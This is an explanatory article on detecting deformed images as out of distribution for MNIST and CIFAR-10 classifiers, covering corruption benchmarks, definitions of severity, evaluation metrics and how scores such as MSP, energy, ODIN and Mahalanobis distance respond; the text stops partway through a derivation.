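# Detecting deformed images as out of distribution on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and how detector scores respond to rising severity

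## What does it mean for a deformed image to be out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. An image classifier is trained on a fixed collection of labelled pictures, but in use it may receive pictures taken with other cameras, in bad light, or of objects that were not in the collection. A detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each incoming image a score, which should be low for images that resemble the training data and high for images that don't. To test the detector, researchers often take ordinary test images and rotate, stretch or blur them, or add noise, by increasing amounts. Each such change is called a deformation, and its strength is called its severity.

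### Two small data sets

Much of this testing uses two old and very small datasets. MNIST holds grey 28 x 28 pixel images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 holds 32 x 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Much of their appeal is that they are small enough to work with on a laptop, which is where Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025) trained detectors for both in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*.

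A classifier for MNIST or CIFAR-10 takes in an image's pixel values and returns ten probabilities that add up to one. It predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), also serves as a measure of confidence. Classifiers make few errors on unaltered test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, reports error rates of 1.69% on the MNIST test digits for a small network and about 5% on CIFAR-10 for a larger one.

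But the classifier has no eleventh output for "none of these", so its ten probabilities must add up to one whatever the input. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed their digit classifier pure random noise, its top probability averaged 91%.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The training distribution is the source of the training images, treated as a probability distribution over pairs of an image *x* and a label *y*. For MNIST, upright handwritten digits are likely under this distribution, while sideways digits, letters and photos of frogs are almost impossible. The undeformed test digits come from the same source, so they are in distribution. Images from any other source are out of distribution.

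Images from a new source can differ from the training images in two ways. In covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label does not. For example, a 7 rotated by 40 degrees no longer looks like the training images, but it is still a 7. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines this formally as a change in the distribution of images, $P_{train}(x) \neq P_{test}(x)$, while the distribution of labels given the image stays the same, $P_{train}(y|x) = P_{test}(y|x)$. In semantic shift, the image belongs to a class that the training set does not contain. If a digit classifier is given a handwritten K, for example, all ten of its possible answers are wrong.

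*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new classes and changes in appearance as independent kinds of shift that call for separate detectors, one to flag a bicycle as an unknown class and another to warn that the system is now running at night. Test sets often combine both shifts. For example, the typeface letters that Hendrycks and Gimpel showed to their MNIST classifier are new classes and also look nothing like handwriting. To isolate the effect of new classes, Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, recommend training on nine of the ten classes, treating the tenth as the anomaly, and repeating this for each class. Deformation tests isolate changes in appearance, since the objects and labels stay the same.

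By the definition above, a set of rotated digits is out of distribution, but researchers disagree about whether a detector *should* flag it. Ahmed and Courville want classifiers to be robust to things like camera and compression artefacts, and want alarms only for changes of meaning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about forty detection methods, likewise count a blurry dog as in-distribution, because a person would still call it a dog. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) takes the opposite view for at least some images. It argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that predictions should be discarded in the bad cases. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose rejecting an image if the deployed classifier gets it wrong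 and accepting it otherwise, so the same blurry dog can be accepted for a robust network and rejected for a weak one.

Deformation seems clearly to be a matter of degree. A 7 rotated by two degrees looks like many of the 7s that people naturally slant, but enough added noise makes it unreadable. Images can fall anywhere between these extremes, so where to draw the line is a choice. Graded tests avoid part of this dispute because they measure how the detector's score changes as severity rises, which doesn't require deciding at what level an image stops being normal.

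### The 5 that turns into a 2

Deformation can turn one digit into another, which is a worse problem than deciding how much deformation puts an image out of distribution. For example, a handwritten 5 flipped top to bottom looks like a 2. Schreyer and colleagues called such digits "imposters" and left them out of their main analysis.

Flipping a 5 is a drastic deformation because it moves nearly every stroke, and the test set still labels the image a 5. But the result is a passable 2, and MNIST contains thousands of 2s. A detector that compares the image with the training images should give it a low out-of-distribution score, and it would be odd to count that as a miss.

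"Deformed" describes how somebody made an image, while "abnormal" describes where the image lies relative to the training distribution. A detector receives only the pixels, so it can at best measure abnormality, and it can measure deformation only to the extent that deformation makes images abnormal. The flipped 5 even falls outside the formal definition of covariate shift, which requires the label given the image to stay the same. Under the training distribution the right label for this picture is "2", but the test set labels it "5".

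A deformed image can still be in distribution. An upside-down 8 is still an 8, and a mirrored photograph of a horse still shows a horse. Across the detectors in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), flipped CIFAR images scored closer to normal images than butterflies or MNIST digits did. A badly scrawled digit in the original MNIST test set can also be abnormal, even though it hasn't been deformed.

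### Scores, thresholds and three ways to grade them

A detector gives each image an OOD score and flags the image if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Here, a higher score means a more abnormal image. For a confidence such as MSP, a lower value means a more abnormal image, so we negate it to get the score.

Choosing a threshold means balancing missed anomalies against false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector's scores rank images without depending on any one threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores as more abnormal than a randomly chosen in-distribution one.

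AUROC is the share of pairs of one clean and one deformed image in which the deformed image has the higher score. Suppose three clean digits score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three deformed ones score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The deformed images at 0.6 and 0.7 score higher than all three clean ones, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The one at 0.3 scores higher than two of the clean images, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 89%. Random scoring would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

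FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector mistakenly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better. With only three clean digits, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to be just above 0.5. The detector then also accepts the deformed digit that scores 0.3. That is one of the three OOD images, so FPR95 is 33%.

A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested plain MSP on a CIFAR-10 network, using cropped pictures from another photo collection as the OOD images. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning the detector accepted more than a third of the OOD images as in-distribution. Papers also differ in which images they count as positive, which changes what FPR95 measures.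 Liang and colleagues count the in-distribution images as positive, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count the OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how rare the anomalies are. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. When the six digits are ranked from highest score to lowest, precision is 1 at the first deformed digit, 1 at the second, and 3/4 at the third, because a clean digit ranks between the second and third. The usual estimate of the area is the average of these three precisions, 92%. The chance level is 50%, the share of deformed images in the mix.

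If we replace each clean digit with a hundred copies, the AUROC stays the same, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs doesn't change. But catching the deformed digit at 0.3 now means accepting a hundred false alarms, so precision at that point falls to 3 in 103, and AUPR drops to 68% (with chance now at 1%). Ahmed and Courville set AUROC aside because it looks too good when anomalies are rare and the goal is to find them. The effect is large in real data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to detect their MNIST classifier's errors, which made up only 1.7% of the test set, AUROC was 97% and AUPR was 48%.

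None of these measures guarantees that an out-of-distribution score reflects whether an image is out of distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. A common score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, reached an AUROC of 53.7%, where chance is 50%. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' features were similar to those of cats.

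### Three questions about the same score

Papers on "detecting distribution shift" can be asking any of the following:

- Does an image's score rise as the deformation gets stronger?
- Can the detector still tell new classes from known ones when the images are deformed?
- Does the score predict which images the classifier will get wrong?

These three tests are easy to confuse because each uses AUROC to measure how well a score separates two groups of images. They differ in how they group the images. A test of response to deformation compares clean images with deformed ones. A test for new classes counts all images from known classes as normal, deformed or not. A test of error prediction groups images by whether the classifier was right, regardless of where they came from.

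The six digits above show how much a detector's AUROC can depend on what it is meant to detect. Their scores separate clean from deformed digits with an AUROC of 89%. Now suppose a letter scores 0.4. It scores higher than two of the three clean digits. But if a rotated 7 is still a 7, the deformed digits must count as normal too, and the letter scores higher than only three of the six, which is chance level. The scores can do even worse at predicting the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier misreads two of the digits, the clean one at 0.2 and the deformed one at 0.3. There are eight pairs of one misread and one correctly read digit, and the misread digit has the higher score in only two of them. That is an AUROC of 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

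Detecting deformation and detecting new classes are conflicting goals. A blurred dog should score high when the goal is to detect blur, but low when it is to detect things that are not dogs. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes as normal on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on new classes that were already hard to tell apart from the known ones.

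Predicting a classifier's errors is a separate problem from OOD detection, as Hendrycks and Gimpel set out in 2016, but later work on OOD detection mostly claimed to catch a classifier's failures while testing something else. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe the mismatch as one between an "outlier label", which records where an image came from, and a "failure label", which records whether the classifier got it wrong. They compared MSP with a feature-distance score on a strong CIFAR-10 network, and measured the error rate among the images that each score would keep, averaged over all thresholds. When the test images included new classes, and every accepted image of a new class counted as an error, feature distance did better on one test set, with 18.5% against 20.8% for MSP. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MSP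 did better, with 1.0% against 1.6%.

A training method can improve the detection of out-of-distribution images but make misclassifications harder to detect. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, once in the ordinary way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at identifying MNIST digits as out of distribution but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes.

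## How are deformed image sets made, and what does severity measure?

To test how a detector responds to severity, researchers need the same images at several strengths of the same deformation. They can download such a set for CIFAR-10, but they usually have to generate one for MNIST because the best-known published MNIST set has only one strength for each deformation.

### CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P

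The ready-made set is CIFAR-10-C, a small edition of a benchmark for how well classifiers cope with spoiled photographs. It comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). The 15 main corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
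- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each group also has one extra corruption, meant for tuning rather than testing: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and colour saturation. All 19 corruptions have five severity levels, and each level covers all 10,000 test photographs, which makes 950,000 images. In the data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption's file starts with the 10,000 images at level 1 and ends with the 10,000 at level 5.

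A level is only a label for a setting in the code. Gaussian noise is the simplest case because it has one setting. The code scales pixel values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then adds a separate random number to every pixel in every colour channel. For an original value $x_i$, the formula in *ConwayNet* (2026), which uses the benchmark's noise corruptions, is

$$\tilde{x}_i = \text{clip}(x_i + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, c^2).$$

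The random numbers average zero and have standard deviation $c$. Clipping resets anything below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the original code, has these settings:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, images up to 32 pixels wide | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise, large images | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
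| Shot noise, images up to 32 pixels wide | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

The severity levels are unevenly spaced. On small images, going from level 2 to level 3 adds twice as much noise as going from level 3 to level 4. Levels also aren't comparable across image sizes, since level 5 on CIFAR-10 is weaker than level 2 on ImageNet.

Shot noise imitates the grain in an image when the camera sensor receives few photons. The code replaces each value $x_i$ with $k_i/c$, where $k_i$ is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean $c\,x_i$. Small counts vary more relative to their size, so a smaller $c$ means stronger noise. Before clipping, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{x_i/c}$. For a mid-grey pixel ($x_i = 0.5$), that is 0.03 at level 1 and 0.10 at level 5, but for a black pixel it is zero at every level. Shot noise therefore changes only the strokes of an MNIST digit, while Gaussian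 noise also speckles the black background that fills most of the image.

Some corruptions also vary within a severity level. For example, the code generates a new fog pattern for each image, so two images at the same level can lose different amounts of detail.

In the companion set, CIFAR-10-P, each test photograph becomes a sequence of frames. In a translation sequence the photograph moves across the frame one pixel at a time, and other sequences gradually rotate, tilt or rescale it. The noise sequences don't get steadily worse, because each frame is the clean photograph with fresh, faint noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how often a classifier's prediction changes between neighbouring frames, and they kept the changes small so that the frames would stay close to the training distribution. On the ImageNet version, the prediction of ResNet-18, a standard network, changed at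 15.6% of the steps in the rescaling sequences. Because the changes are small, CIFAR-10-P is suitable for testing how a detector responds to very slight deformation, but not to strong deformation.

### MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, made a similar set for digits. They started with 31 corruptions and kept 15:

- Noise and blur: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur and motion blur.
- Geometric changes: shear, scale, rotation and translation.
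- Changes of lighting or visibility: brightness, fog and spatter.
- Drawn or inverted marks: a stripe of inverted pixels, a dotted line, a zigzag, and Canny edges, which replaces the digit with its outline.

They left out corruptions that looked alike or that caused similar errors. For each corruption they kept, they tuned the strength until networks made more mistakes but a person could still read the digit. They checked legibility themselves by looking through the images.

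MNIST-C was published with each corruption at a single tuned strength. Mu and Gilmer released code for all 31 corruptions, and researchers have to regenerate the images with it to test a detector at several strengths. They should also publish their settings, because the name "MNIST-C" refers only to the tuned strength.

In 2019, the corruptions reduced accuracy by very different amounts. A simple convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, had an accuracy of 99.22% on clean digits and an average of 90.7% over the 15 corruptions. The benchmark average is 91.21% because it counts the clean digits as a sixteenth entry. Translation cut accuracy to 56.33% and Canny edges to 67.17%, and these two caused more than half of all the errors. Accuracy was still 98.26% with shot noise and 98.09% with dotted lines.

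The network's accuracy on digits shifted sideways was only 56.33% because every digit in its MNIST training data was centred. When Mu and Gilmer trained it further on shifted digits, its accuracy on them rose to 99.07%. Moving a digit sideways doesn't make it harder to read, so the original accuracy is a poor guide to how damaged the images look.

### Rotating, shifting and redrawing digits

Some deformations have natural units, which makes the tests easy for other researchers to repeat. In a rotation sweep, a researcher turns every test digit by 15 degrees, then 30, and so on up to 180. In a translation sweep, the shift grows by a pixel or two at a time.

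A larger deformation setting doesn't always give a stranger image. After a half turn, a 6 looks like an ordinary 9. MNIST images have a margin of about four pixels around the digit, so larger shifts can cut off strokes as well as move the digit off centre. Rotating by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees also softens the edges a little, because the code has to interpolate between pixels. A detector's score may then be responding partly to blur.

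*Morpho-MNIST* (2019), by Castro and colleagues, is a set of digits altered by software that thins, thickens or locally swells the strokes, or breaks them with small gaps. The software also measures each digit's stroke thickness, length, slant, width and height, so researchers can state severity as a property of the finished image and compare it with the range found in unaltered digits. A thin digit may, after thickening, have strokes no thicker than those of many unaltered digits, which would give a detector little basis for flagging it.

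### Elastic deformation

Elastic deformation bends a digit as though somebody had drawn it on rubber. Wong, Gatt and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding data augmentation for classification*, used it to produce extra training digits. The rule for moving each pixel is

$$R_w = R_o + \alpha\, u(x, y),$$

where $R_o$ is the pixel's original position, $R_w$ is its new position, and $u(x, y)$ is an arrow of length one that gives the direction of movement at that point. To make the arrows, the code fills two grids with random numbers, one for horizontal movement and one for vertical. It smooths both grids by averaging neighbouring values under a bell curve of width $\sigma$, then normalises the result.

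The strength $\alpha$ is the distance moved, in pixels. If the arrow at position (10, 14) is (0.6, 0.8), then $\alpha = 5$ moves that pixel to (13, 18), which is five pixels away.

Severity also depends on the amount of smoothing, $\sigma$. Wong and colleagues used $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\sigma = 20$. On an image 28 pixels wide, that much smoothing makes neighbouring pixels move in nearly the same direction, so the digit bends gently. With a small $\sigma$, the same $\alpha$ could tear the strokes apart because neighbouring pixels would move in different directions. Two elastic sweeps are therefore comparable only if they use the same $\sigma$.

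Wong and colleagues found that some digits became hard for a person to recognise at displacements of 8 pixels or more, because an essential part of the digit had moved out of the frame or a kink had made it illegible. This gives a rough upper limit for elastic tests on MNIST, beyond which some images no longer count as covariate shift.

### Level 3 blur and level 3 noise

CIFAR-10-C's levels go from mild to strong within each corruption, but two corruptions at the same level need not be equally severe. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not aim for any particular distance between clean and corrupted images, as *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) points out.

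Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured the results. They compared clean and corrupted versions of 500 CIFAR-10 images at every level. They also tested a classifier that uses CLIP, a large image model with training data from the web, and that had an accuracy of 94.8% on clean images. These are their figures for four corruptions at level 3:

| Corruption at level 3 | Typical pixel change (out of 255) | Structural similarity | Accuracy |
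|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 9 | 0.93 | 75% |
| Motion blur | 19 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Gaussian noise | 20 | 0.74 | 54% |
| Fog | 32 | 0.76 | 91% |

The pixel change is a root-mean-square difference, converted here from the paper's peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), which measure the same thing on a logarithmic scale. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark and is 1 for identical images.

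Motion blur and Gaussian noise change the pixels by almost the same amount, but blur lowers the classifier's accuracy by 16 points and noise lowers it by 41. Fog lowers accuracy least, even though it changes the pixels most. JPEG compression changes the pixels least but lowers accuracy more than motion blur does.

A higher severity level isn't guaranteed to be worse. Motion blur has the same PSNR, structural similarity and accuracy at levels 3 and 4, to the precision that Zhang, Prasse and colleagues report. If a detector's score stays flat between those two levels, it may be because the images are about equally degraded.

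The levels don't match for human viewers either. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) sets its Gaussian noise so that it looks about as bad as the other corruptions of the same grade. Its "mild" setting is 0.1, the value CIFAR-10-C uses for level 5. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses the larger ImageNet-C pictures, leaves out level 5 because the object is often too obscured to classify.

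### Four definitions of severity

The simplest measure of severity is the deformation's own parameter, such as degrees of rotation, pixels of displacement, or the standard deviation of the noise. It is exact and repeatable, and it usually puts images with the same type of deformation in a sensible order. But it can't be used to compare different types, because units such as degrees of rotation and the standard deviation of noise have no common scale.

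Researchers have used pixel distance as a common unit for matching deformations. For example, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues added six corruptions of their own and adjusted the settings using PSNR and structural similarity. Two of these had identical PSNR on CIFAR-10 at level 5, but the classifier's accuracy was 64% on the one that removes whole rows or columns of pixels and 23% on the one that removes single pixels in a regular grid. Pixel distance is especially misleading for geometric deformations, because shifting a thin stroke by its own width changes most of the pixels it touches without making the digit any harder to read.

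Accuracy loss measures something people care about, but it depends on the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich use it to make corruptions easier to compare. They add up a classifier's error rates over the five levels of a corruption, then divide by the same total for AlexNet, an older network. The adjustment would differ with another reference network, sometimes by a lot. On MNIST-C's brightened digits, Mu and Gilmer's simple network had an accuracy of 97%, while three other networks, trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, had accuracies of 45%, 31% and 10% on the same images.

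Accuracy loss also depends on the data set. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020), Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.05 reduced accuracy to about 18% for an MNIST classifier and about 63% for a CIFAR classifier. The paper attributes the difference to MNIST's plain backgrounds being easier to disrupt than the varied backgrounds of photographs.

If researchers choose severity levels so that a classifier's accuracy falls steadily, they also bias detector tests in favor of that classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) over scores that don't use the classifier.

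Human legibility is the slowest to measure because people have to look at the images, and they will disagree about borderline cases. It is most useful as a cut-off, because once nobody can read a digit, its original label no longer describes the picture and a classifier's "error" on it means little.

For most graded tests, the parameter is probably the best way to order the images, provided that researchers check that the images are still legible at the top of the range and also report pixel distance and accuracy. An average over all corruptions "at level 3" is much harder to interpret, because it mixes fog that barely affects a classifier with noise that nearly halves its accuracy.

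### Keeping the test fair

A detector should not be trained or tuned on the deformations used to test it. Mu and Gilmer measured how much difference this makes for classifiers. They trained their simple network further on 30 of their 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out. On average, accuracy on the missing corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. When they trained on all 31, average accuracy reached 98.0%, but most of that gain came from training on the same corruptions used in the test.

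The small average gain in the first experiment combines large gains and large losses. Training on the other 30 corruptions raised accuracy on translated digits from 56% to 87%, but lowered it from 91% to 75% on striped digits and from 96% to 85% on rescaled ones. Training on many deformations therefore doesn't guarantee good accuracy on a new one. Because the result depends so much on which deformation is held out, it is better to hold out each in turn than to test only one.

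Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on their test corruptions and ask researchers to state clearly if they have done so. They allow training with other distortions and with ordinary cropping and mirroring, and they supply the four extra corruptions for tuning. These extras still overlap with the main test. Speckle noise, one of the extras, is stronger on brighter pixels, as is shot noise in the main test, so tuning a detector on speckle noise partly prepares it for shot noise. A stricter test would keep whole families apart, for example by tuning on blur and testing on noise and rotation.

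Thresholds need the same care. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure called OD-test, which uses three data sets:

1. Train the underlying model on the source data, such as MNIST.
2. Use a second data set as the outliers, and choose the threshold that best separates it from held-out source images.
3. Measure accuracy on fresh source images and a third data set, which played no part in the first two steps.

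Shafaei and colleagues trained a network directly to separate the source data set from one set of outliers. It was almost perfect on those two data sets, but its average accuracy on a third data set was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Their outliers were mostly other image collections, with no graded deformations, but the procedure is easy to apply to deformed images. A researcher could choose the threshold with motion blur and then test it on rotated images.

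AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can still vary widely between training runs of the same network. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same CIFAR-10 network ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. Classification accuracy barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. But when they used photographs of house numbers as OOD images, the best and worst seeds differed by 50 points of AUROC for a nearest-neighbour score, which measures feature distance to the closest training images. Depending on the seed, this score could rank first or last among the seven compared.

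Small differences in architecture also mattered. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions of ResNet, with accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%. When the detector's score was based on the classifier's largest raw output, AUROC on the house numbers ranged from 70% to 89%. The nearest-neighbour score performed best for two of the versions but not for the third. By comparison, the best and second-best detectors in the published benchmark results they list never differ by more than 2.5 points.

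A severity curve from a single network could easily reflect that network's quirks. To find out whether the curve is typical, researchers have to repeat the whole test with several seeds and architectures. Adding more test images is unlikely to help, since the results barely changed when Szyc and colleagues drew different samples of OOD images for the same network. They did not test deformed images, so the variation between networks could be smaller or larger for those.

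## How does a detector turn an image into a score?

How a detector responds to rising severity depends on what its score measures. Most detectors compute their score from values inside the classifier, which processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called features (512 of them in ResNet-18). The final layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A detector can compute its score from the probabilities, the logits or the features. Some detectors instead use a separate model that rebuilds images or estimates how probable they are.

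### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

If the logits for $K$ classes are $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

The OOD score from MSP is $-\max_i p_i$. Training pushes the correct class's logit well above the others, and an image that lacks the usual features of any one class should produce smaller gaps between logits.

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, uses all the probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried $\log K - H$, which measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. Its results closely followed those of MSP.

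Noise and blur should raise both scores because they hide the details that distinguish similar classes. But the scores may not keep rising, because at extreme severity a noisy digit is nearly pure noise, on which Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier was highly confident. As a digit rotates, the scores should rise when it stops resembling any particular digit and fall when it starts to resemble another. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite earlier work in which a model confidently assigned a rotated MNIST digit to the wrong class.

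A plot of average MSP can also obscure the effect of mild deformation. If only one other logit is large enough to matter and the top logit exceeds it by 10, MSP is 0.99995. Reducing that gap to 7 lowers MSP only to 0.9991. AUROC may still reflect the drop, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them:

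$$E = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j}.$$

The largest logit dominates the sum, so energy is roughly the negative of that logit. An image with strong evidence for some class has low energy, and higher energy means a more abnormal image.

Suppose a clean image has the logits in the first row below. One deformation halves them and another lowers each by 3.

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
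| (6, 1, 0) | 0.991 | 0.06 | -6.01 |
| (3, 0.5, 0) | 0.883 | 0.44 | -3.12 |
| (3, -2, -3) | 0.991 | 0.06 | -3.01 |

Halving the logits changes all three scores. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves MSP and entropy unchanged, because the common factor $e^{-3}$ cancels in the softmax formula, but it raises energy by 3. Liu and colleagues relate MSP to energy by $\log(\text{MSP}) = E + f_{\max}$. In the first row, the right side is -6.01 + 6 = -0.01, the logarithm of 0.991.

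Real deformations will rarely lower every logit by the same amount, but new kinds of image can come close. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph with an MSP of 1.0 and an energy of -11.19, and a picture of a house number with an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of -7.11. Across six outside image collections, using energy instead of MSP reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. However, energy's AUROC was slightly lower than MSP's on house numbers and three points lower on textures.

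Contrast loss should behave like the second row of the table. It pulls every pixel towards grey, and networks usually subtract the average colour from their input, so halving the contrast roughly halves the numbers that enter the first layer. Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. If such a network had no constant terms, halving its input would halve its logits. Real networks have constant terms, so this is an approximation. Once the image is blank grey, the score depends only on the constants, not on what the picture originally showed.

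By the same reasoning, raising the contrast makes an image look more normal to the detector. Doubling the logits to (12, 2, 0) gives an MSP of 0.99995 and an energy of -12.0.

Blur should raise energy, because weaker edges give weaker evidence for every class. Noise is harder to predict because it can hide the evidence, but it can also activate many features at once and make the logits larger, in which case an energy detector would miss the noise. Rotation should affect energy much as it affects MSP.

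Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers energy on familiar images, so an image's energy reflects how probable it is. This seems to me only partly right, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit of an image would change its energy but not the loss, so training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, which affects energy.

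### ODIN

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced, makes two changes to MSP. The first is to divide every logit by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this score is MSP, which depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the second-highest. At $T = 1000$ it depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Liang and colleagues give the example of a dog photograph whose "dog" logit is only a little above its "cat" logit but far above "truck". The high "cat" logit lowers MSP a lot but hardly affects the average gap.

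The second change is to nudge every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises confidence:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how strongly confidence responds to each pixel. Liang and colleagues found that it is usually larger for CIFAR-10 images than for out-of-distribution ones, so the nudge raises confidence more on CIFAR-10 images and widens the difference in confidence between the two groups. The OOD score is $-S(\tilde{x};T)$.

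ODIN should respond less than MSP when blur only makes a dog look more like a cat. Halving the contrast should halve the average gap but leave the gradient about the same, so only ODIN's first change helps detect lower contrast. Noise could make the gradient larger or smaller. ODIN still can't detect an equal drop in all logits, because the average gap stays the same (5.5 in both the first and third rows of the table).

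Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images from each outside collection they tested. Zhang and colleagues tuned on separate images and used a different network. In their CIFAR-10 tests, ODIN had an AUROC of 82.9% on new classes similar to the known ones, compared with 88.0% for MSP.

### Distance from the training images

The Mahalanobis score, a measure of feature distance, comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features, the detector first computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describing how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class, in units of that variation:

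$$M(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and an image differs from the class average by 2 on the first and 1 on the second. Its score is 4/4 + 1/0.25 = 5. The smaller difference contributes more because that feature normally varies less.

This formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) drops both assumptions. Its method divides each image's feature vector by its length, so that only the direction matters, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis. The Mahalanobis results varied widely between test collections,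 with 6% of images wrongly accepted in one collection of scenes and 84% in another.

Noise should increase both distances by producing combinations of features that no training image has. Rotation should increase them until the image starts to look like another class. The effect of blur and contrast loss is harder to predict, because they also make the features smaller in magnitude. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in many ImageNet networks, images with small-magnitude features got low Mahalanobis scores whether or not they were in distribution. This explains why black or single-colour images often pass as normal.

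A simple calculation shows how contrast loss could cause this. Suppose it multiplies an image's $d$ features by a factor $c$, and the bell-shaped assumption holds. The expected squared distance to the image's own class is then

$$c^2 d + (1-c)^2 m, \qquad m = \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c.$$

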